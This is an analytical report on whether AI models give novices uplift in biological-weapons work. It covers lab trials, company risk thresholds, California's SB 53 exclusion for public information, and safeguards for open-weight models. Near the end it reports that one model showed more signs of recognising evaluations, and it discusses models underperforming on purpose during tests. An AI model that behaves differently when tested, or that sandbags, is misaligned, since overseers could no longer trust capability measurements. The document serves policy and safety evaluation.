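Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a much smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The work took about three days. Five had only the internet, and five also had o1, an OpenAI model older than those used in the larger trial.

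On the first attempt, one person in the internet-only group completed all three days' work, compared with three in the o1 group. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet-only group and four in the o1 group. A laboratory test then confirmed the product for two people in the internet-only group and three in the o1 group.

The paper is inconsistent about the second attempt. The text mentions one additional success in the internet-only group, which would make two in total, but the table of individual results lists two additional successes, which matches the text's total of three. The groups are so small that this discrepancy of one success is as large as the final difference between them.

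Chance could also easily explain the first-attempt result. If the model made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would end up in the AI group about a quarter of the time.

The comparison is also harder to interpret than the larger trial's, because specialists helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, sometimes by suggesting another prompt. The internet-only group therefore had expert help that a lone attacker would lack, and the AI group's results partly reflect the specialists' advice. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say the results are consistent with uplift, but that measuring the uplift would take more participants.

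The researchers' observations are more informative than their counts. In early sessions, they used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak because they expected beginners to prefer it to text. Participants found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-based o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but participants complained that its answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed their work.

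The Los Alamos team concluded that uplift studies should put detailed description ahead of statistical tests, because people and circumstances vary too much for a simple yes or no. They recommend recording exactly where participants go wrong, then turning those points into tests that evaluators can give to each new model. The reanalysis of the cloning task shows how useful such records can be, since the original success rates didn't show why people had failed. But description can't replace a large comparison. In the larger trial, 53 people with LLMs succeeded at cell culture, as did 42 people in the internet-only group. Without that second group, an observer might have credited the models with all 53 successes.

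### The UK institute's findings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published more worrying findings. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's conclusion, from internal studies, that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". On its own, this statement doesn't show how many novices would have succeeded without an LLM.

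The institute did compare LLMs with the internet for written work, and found that LLMs made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that laboratory work has since shown AI-generated protocols to be feasible. This is stronger evidence than most written tests provide, because in those tests experts can only judge whether a plan should work. It doesn't show how often a novice could follow such a protocol successfully.

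A fivefold increase in feasible plans is compatible with a 1.4-fold increase in practical success, because the two figures come from different tasks and a person needs more than a plan.

AISI also reports that the best models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot failed laboratory experiments. This help could matter a great deal if novices can use it, because repeated failure was common in the Active Site trial. However, the models available in that trial included some that outscored most virologists on written troubleshooting questions, and they did not produce a clear improvement.

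Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies, including the institute's, as rare, and as very small, short or both. The institute's findings are a good reason to run larger trials, but they don't outweigh the results from 153 people.

### The missing trials

No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public as of early November 2026. Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in the year, according to Hindustan Times, but no results seem to be available yet. The best laboratory evidence therefore concerns models more than a year old.

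No public study seems to have compared experienced biologists with and without AI in a laboratory, although several have compared them on written tasks. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might gain more than novices. Joe Torres, who led the 2025 trial with Righetti, said the field lacks good data on whether AI most helps experienced laboratory workers or people who are very good at using AI.

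One trial could address both questions. Researchers could recruit novices and trained biologists, give half of each group a thorough course in using LLMs, and decide at random who gets a model for the laboratory work. If the course helped only the people who had a model, that would show the 2025 trial underestimated what a skilled user could get from AI. If it helped nobody, the limit would more likely be the models or the users' laboratory skills.

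A trial that repeated the core sequence with novices would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate with LLMs, assuming 6.6% again succeeded without them. That would make it more than three times the size of the 2025 trial.

The 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year, and few people have experience of running such studies. Money is not the main obstacle to running them, according to METR. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that Righetti gives for LAB-Bench, one of the written tests. Righetti suggests holding a trial about every six months and using its results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is relatively cheap.

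Trials with experts would be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and it isn't obvious how to score a team trying to make something new rather than follow an established method. The work would also need closer supervision, because its results could be hazardous.

Other gaps in the evidence may never close completely. Public experiments have not shown whether AI can help someone make a dangerous pathogen or keep production going long enough to make a weapon at scale. A dangerous pathogen may behave differently from the harmless virus used in the trial. Hindustan Times points out that making parts of a biological weapon to show that AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

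## How companies and laws use the comparison

AI companies release new models every few months, but a laboratory trial takes much longer, so they usually have to judge a model's danger without one. The largest developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules on the same danger. The thresholds and laws differ in how they compare AI with other sources, so whether a given answer counts as a risk can depend on the wording.

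### OpenAI's "High" threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches one of them, "High," if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" assistance, or uplift, is help the person would not otherwise have had.

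OpenAI classifies a model as "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a weapon without human involvement when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing a "High" model. It must stop developing a "Critical" model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

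ChatGPT came out in 2022, so a 2021 baseline leaves out modern chatbots, along with everything else published since. Suppose a university posted an excellent free video course on cell culture in 2024, and a model can now teach the same material. The model provides real help compared with the tools of 2021, but it may add nothing to today's internet. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the comparison group had the internet of 2025 without AI, so the trial could have found less uplift than one that followed OpenAI's wording exactly.

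OpenAI also uses 2021 as an example baseline when it decides which dangers to track. It tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, using existing tools without frontier AI. Biological weapons are decades old, so they qualify only because the rule includes the attacker and the cost. Some states could have made such a weapon in 2021, but a novice probably could not. OpenAI no longer tracks nuclear weapons as closely. It notes that basic design information is public, but the necessary expertise is classified and the materials are hard to get.

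OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a danger only if it is also plausible, measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that the framework covers only specific, measurable dangers. This limit could matter for AI help to expert teams, which is harder to measure than help to novices.

Other companies' models don't change OpenAI's capability threshold, but they can change the safeguards OpenAI applies to a model that reaches it. If another developer releases a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI measures capability against a fixed baseline from 2021, so it could rate a model "High" because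 of what AI has added since then and still protect it less because a similar model is already available.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the systems the company is building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 17 November, still used the "High" and "Critical" levels for biology.

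### Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

Anthropic, which rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, also has two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to produce novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

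CB-1 is close to OpenAI's "High" level. CB-2 resembles "Critical", but "Critical" also covers a model that can do all the work itself, even for a known weapon.

"Significantly" and "meaningful" are not defined by a number, so two evaluators could read the same trial and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. The laboratory trial's central estimate was that LLMs made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. One evaluator might call that significant because a successful attack could kill many people, while another might dismiss it because most novices still failed at the harder tasks.

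### How test scores become a rating

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets "indicative thresholds" for them, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a given capability level. A group of senior staff reviews the results, can order deeper studies such as laboratory trials, and recommends a response. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

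On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, but refuses fewer questions. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and got 78.3% right, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right. Because the weights are identical, the 15-point gap in correct answers probably reflects Astra's refusals more than any lack of knowledge.

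OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as correct, to estimate how much ability the remaining refusals might hide. GPT-Rosalind-6 then scored 85.0%, above the indicative threshold of 80% for "High". With this adjustment, it passed the thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI rated it "High".

The threshold is about how much a novice gains over the tools of 2021, but these tests measured only the model. No novice took part, and nobody tried to answer the questions with the 2021 tools. OpenAI has in effect decided that a model scoring 80% might help a novice enough to matter, and a score of 85% doesn't show whether that is true. Infobae reports that OpenAI cautions that the tests cover specific abilities and do not fully examine a model's capacity to cause biological harm.

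### Decisions made without proof of uplift

Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including tighter security against theft of the model's weights and classifiers that block dangerous requests about weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 had passed the relevant threshold, but that it could not clearly rule this out the way it had for every earlier model. It added the safeguards even though the 2.5-fold gain in its planning trial was well below the fivefold improvement it had treated as a sign of significant added risk.

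OpenAI took a similar step two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users, as "High" in biology and chemistry. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the rating precautionary. In June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "High" level, according to Fortune (2025).

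By 2026 the focus had shifted to more capable attackers. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The two judgements are compatible because CB-2 also requires that the weapon be able to do far more damage than past catastrophes. Every attack plan that expert teams wrote with Mythos 5 had critical gaps, which gives some support to Anthropic's view. But the exercise had no internet-only group, so it could not show how much the model had added.

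In November 2026 OpenAI rated two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, "High" for biology and chemistry. SecureBio tested Astra before its release, and *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi doubted that either model deserved the "Critical" rating for biology but was not confident in that judgment.

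### Should a company act because it cannot rule out uplift?

The main practical argument for acting early is that good evidence comes well after a model's release. Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. If Anthropic had waited for a trial of that quality before adding the stronger safeguards, people could have used the model without them for most of a year.

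Requiring a company to show that its model is safe also counters the company's temptation to test too little, and it gives the job to the party that knows the most about the model.

No trial can prove that a model gives no uplift. At best, it can show that any uplift is probably below a certain size, and even that takes many participants. Suppose 5% of novices would succeed at a task without AI, and a company wants to show that its model raises this rate by no more than 5 percentage points. Even if the model had no effect, the trial would need about 235 people per group for an 80% chance of showing this. The 2025 laboratory trial had about 76 per group. A company that keeps its safeguards until it has ruled out uplift may therefore keep them indefinitely, whatever the model can do.

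Ratings can also become less informative. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biology in July 2025 and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating 16 months later, although the newer model is much more capable. Governments can tell from the label that OpenAI applied its stronger safeguards to both models, but not how much more help the newer one could give an attacker.

The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant benefit for novices, which weakens the claim that those models had already made weapons accessible to beginners. Critics could also use this result to argue that the precautionary decisions of that year were false alarms, but the trial was too small and too narrow to settle the question.

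Ruling out danger may also be getting harder for reasons unrelated to biology. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. A model that recognises a test might answer differently than it would for a real user, so a low score would be less reassuring. OpenAI says that if a model seems to be underperforming on purpose, the company will either find a way to overcome this or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

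A company could act early and still let later evidence count, but it would have to say, when it adds a safeguard, which result would lead it to relax that safeguard. For example, it could promise to review its filters if a laboratory trial with a current model showed that any increase in novices' success rate was below a stated number of percentage points. Outsiders could then see whether the company was still responding to evidence or had made the safeguard permanent by default.

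### California's exclusion for public information

California wrote the comparison with public sources into law in September 2025, in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act applies to developers who train models with more than a set amount of computing power, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they deploy a new model.

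The effect of California's SB 53 depends largely on what counts as a catastrophic risk, because the law doesn't ban any model or set its own capability threshold. According to *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, one such risk is that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon. But the definition excludes risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Foundation models are AI systems trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and they include the main LLMs.

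The exclusion was a late addition to the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill in response to opponents. Other changes removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### Three answers under the exclusion

Suppose a model tells a student the temperature at which baker's yeast grows best. Many textbooks and websites contain the same fact in almost the same words, so the exclusion clearly applies. It is less clear whether it applies if the only other source is an expensive textbook or a paywalled journal article. Anyone can pay to read these, so they are arguably "publicly accessible", but the law doesn't define that phrase.

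A summary of many papers is harder to classify. If a model combines findings from 40 papers into two clear pages, each finding is public but the summary is new. A developer could argue that the "information" is the individual findings, so the exclusion covers the summary. An opponent could argue that the information is the summary itself, and that it doesn't exist elsewhere in a substantially similar form.

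The opponent seems to have the better argument. Courts usually try to give every word of a law some effect, and the words about form would add little if each fact only had to be public somewhere. The committee's analysis also describes the exclusion as covering information in "substantially the same form as a publicly available source", which suggests a comparison with one source, not 40. If someone had already published a review article covering the same papers, the exclusion would probably apply under either reading.

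This reading also better fits what a summary does in practice. As with the hobbyist's antique radio, one guide can be much easier to find than five scattered facts. A law that treated the two as equivalent would leave out much of the help that a model provides and a search engine doesn't.

Tailored troubleshooting is the least likely of the three to fall within the exclusion. Suppose a beginner sends a photograph of a yeast culture, describes the past three days' work and asks what went wrong. No website discusses that particular culture, but the model's answer might be that the yeast has run out of sugar, and a forum may contain the same advice for a similar problem. The developer could then say that the answer was public, though this would be harder to defend if the answer depended on details in the photograph.

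The beginner might also ask 200 such questions over several weeks. A similar reply to each one might exist online, but the whole series, in the right order and fitted to one person's mistakes, would not. The law doesn't specify whether to judge each reply separately or the help as a whole. However, it describes the danger as expert-level assistance, which a series of replies could amount to even if no single reply did.

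The exclusion mentions only information that a model outputs, but AI agents also do work. If an agent runs specialist software for a user who could not have run it alone, the exclusion may not protect the developer, even if the software and its manual are public.

It is also unclear what counts as a source other than a foundation model. A chatbot's answer doesn't become public information in this sense just because another chatbot gives the same answer. But people now write many web pages with AI. If someone posts a chatbot's explanation on a website, a developer might argue that the website is the source, while a regulator might reply that the explanation came from a foundation model. A narrow scientific tool, such as one trained only on proteins, might not be a foundation model, so its published results could count as a public source.

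The exclusion also has no fixed date. If a scientist publishes a hazardous finding in 2027, a model's answer that repeats it in a similar form will then fall within the exclusion. The same answer could still count as help under OpenAI's threshold, because nobody had that finding in 2021.

### What depends on the exclusion

Developers are the first to judge what the law covers, when they write their frameworks and assess their models. The exclusion also affects what they must report after an attack. The incidents they must report to the state include harm resulting from a catastrophic risk. If an attacker killed 60 people with a model's help, the developer might argue that everything the model supplied was public, so the deaths did not result from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it and this reporting duty did not apply.

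The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer who sincerely applied a generous reading of the exclusion might qualify for this exemption. Companies could reduce the doubt by explaining in their published frameworks how they treat summaries and troubleshooting.

Companies can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53, and the document also covers the EU's code of practice. When it published the framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI can therefore treat a danger as serious under its own 2021 baseline even if California's definition would exclude it. But SB 53 requires developers to comply with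 the framework they publish under the law, so the state may find it harder to enforce promises that appear only in a voluntary document.

### How other laws draw the line

SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 also excluded public information, but only if an ordinary person could reasonably get it from other sources. That wording is closer to the idea of uplift, because it depends on who is searching. A fact in an obscure technical archive may be public, but an ordinary person might have no realistic chance of finding it. SB 53's wording better distinguishes scattered facts from a finished explanation. Neither bill specifies how much time or skill the person is assumed to have.

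The bills also differ on which AI models can count as alternative sources of information. SB 1047 excluded only the large models it covered, so information from a smaller model might have counted as public. SB 53 excludes foundation models of any size.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed covered "critical harm", such as a weapon killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people. Later amendments made the act much closer to California's law and its definition of catastrophic risk, so developers will likely face similar questions about how to interpret the law in both states.

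The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has no comparable exclusion. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that do agree to assess whether a model could significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact they could achieve. A model's summary of public papers could lower a barrier even if it contained only public information, but a developer would still need some baseline to judge by how much.

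| Rule | What it compares the model's help with | Could a clear summary of 40 public papers count as a risk? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "High" threshold | Tools available in 2021 | Yes, if such help enabled novices to create a known threat |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | What an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources | Possibly, if an ordinary person could not have got the information from the papers |
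| SB 53 | Public information in a substantially similar form | Probably, if nobody had published a similar summary |
| EU code of practice | No exclusion for public information | Yes, if it significantly lowered barriers |

All four concern the model and its developer. The American law on bomb-making instructions, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), depends instead on what the person giving the information knew or intended. It can apply even when the information is already public.

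### The US government's finding of 2024

The comparison with the internet also influenced an early federal review. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, examined models whose weights anyone can download. The *Public Safety* chapter of its report concluded that no model at the time, open or closed, gave people more help with tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet.

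This claim was stronger than the evidence supported. The trials available then, from RAND and OpenAI, had found no significant uplift but were too small to exclude a moderate effect. NTIA's only footnote to the sentence gives a possible exception, Google's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Elsewhere in the chapter, the agency says it is unclear how the information from open models compares with what people can get from closed models and search engines.

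NTIA warned that future models might pose a risk if they became much better at multi-step reasoning or if developers trained them on specialised data. Within months, companies began releasing models trained to reason step by step, and later trials found large gains on written tasks. NTIA's 2024 finding therefore applies to the models of that time and provides little evidence about those of 2026.

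### Which controls reach which source

Most of the available controls work on only one source of help.

| Control | Books, papers and websites | A model on a company's servers | A downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | No effect | Works | Works until someone removes them |
| Classifiers and account monitoring | No effect | Works | The developer cannot enforce them |
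| Access only for vetted users | No effect | Works | No effect once the weights are public |
| Screening of DNA orders | Works | Works | Works |

Here, a control "works" if it can have an effect, even if it sometimes fails. Even perfect safeguards on AI models could remove only the risk that AI adds. In the earlier invented example, AI raised the risk from 10 expected deaths a year to 15. Perfect safeguards would return the figure to 10, because attackers would still have everything they had before. Screening that stopped half of all attempts would reduce the 15 to 7.5, whether the attackers had learned from a chatbot or a textbook.

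Screening DNA orders targets the step where someone tries to turn knowledge into material. It doesn't stop attackers who don't need to order DNA or who can buy it from a seller that doesn't screen. In its 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about mandatory screening only in combination with protections for AI models, so the results can't show how much each would contribute.

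Vetted access is meant to keep a model useful to scientists while denying its help to attackers. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 only to approved organisations, which must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use and adequate control over who can use the model. Government bodies have a separate route, limited to approved work in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. Customers must have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or an important decision. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, the model still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

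Vetting an organisation doesn't guarantee that everyone who works there is trustworthy. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and that laboratory might well have passed such a check. Limits on individual users and review by colleagues are therefore important, but the customer is responsible for most of this oversight.

### Models whose weights are public

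A model that anyone can download can answer questions about a particular problem, as a chatbot can, but like a textbook, it stays available even if its developer later regrets releasing it, and nobody can see who is using it. NTIA points out that protections that work on a company's own servers don't work reliably on a downloaded model.

When a company releases a model's weights, the only protections users usually get are the refusals trained into the model, because classifiers and account monitoring run separately on the company's servers. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which is not an open model, and found that an early version with its separate classifiers switched off rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them, and the versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout. If a company released the weights of a model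 like that early version, the model would rarely refuse those requests.

Trained refusals are also easy to remove once someone has the weights. NTIA cites a 2023 study in which removing the safety training from one of Meta's models cost less than $200 and left its performance intact. Users can also add abilities that the developer left out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave NTIA the example of Evo, an AI model trained on DNA. Less than a month after its release, the center said, someone had trained it further on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability was "far from final".

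To measure the uplift from an open model, an evaluator has to test what the model could do after someone has modified it. OpenAI says its tests should account for further training by attackers if it plans to release a model's weights, and it treats such a release as a change that can require a new assessment.

Open weights also have safety benefits. Independent researchers can examine the model for faults, and outside auditors can check the developer's claims about it. Hospitals and laboratories can run the model on sensitive data without sending that data to another company. In 2024, NTIA weighed such benefits and recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open models yet. Its finding that models at the time offered no uplift made that choice easier. A developer releasing a more capable model now would need new evidence that the model's uplift is small.

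A capable open model also strengthens the argument that withholding a later, similar one would achieve little. OpenAI's framework leaves room for this argument by allowing the company to relax its safeguards in response to a rival with weaker ones. California's law leaves less room for it, because the law doesn't count a foundation model as a public source, even if anyone can download it.
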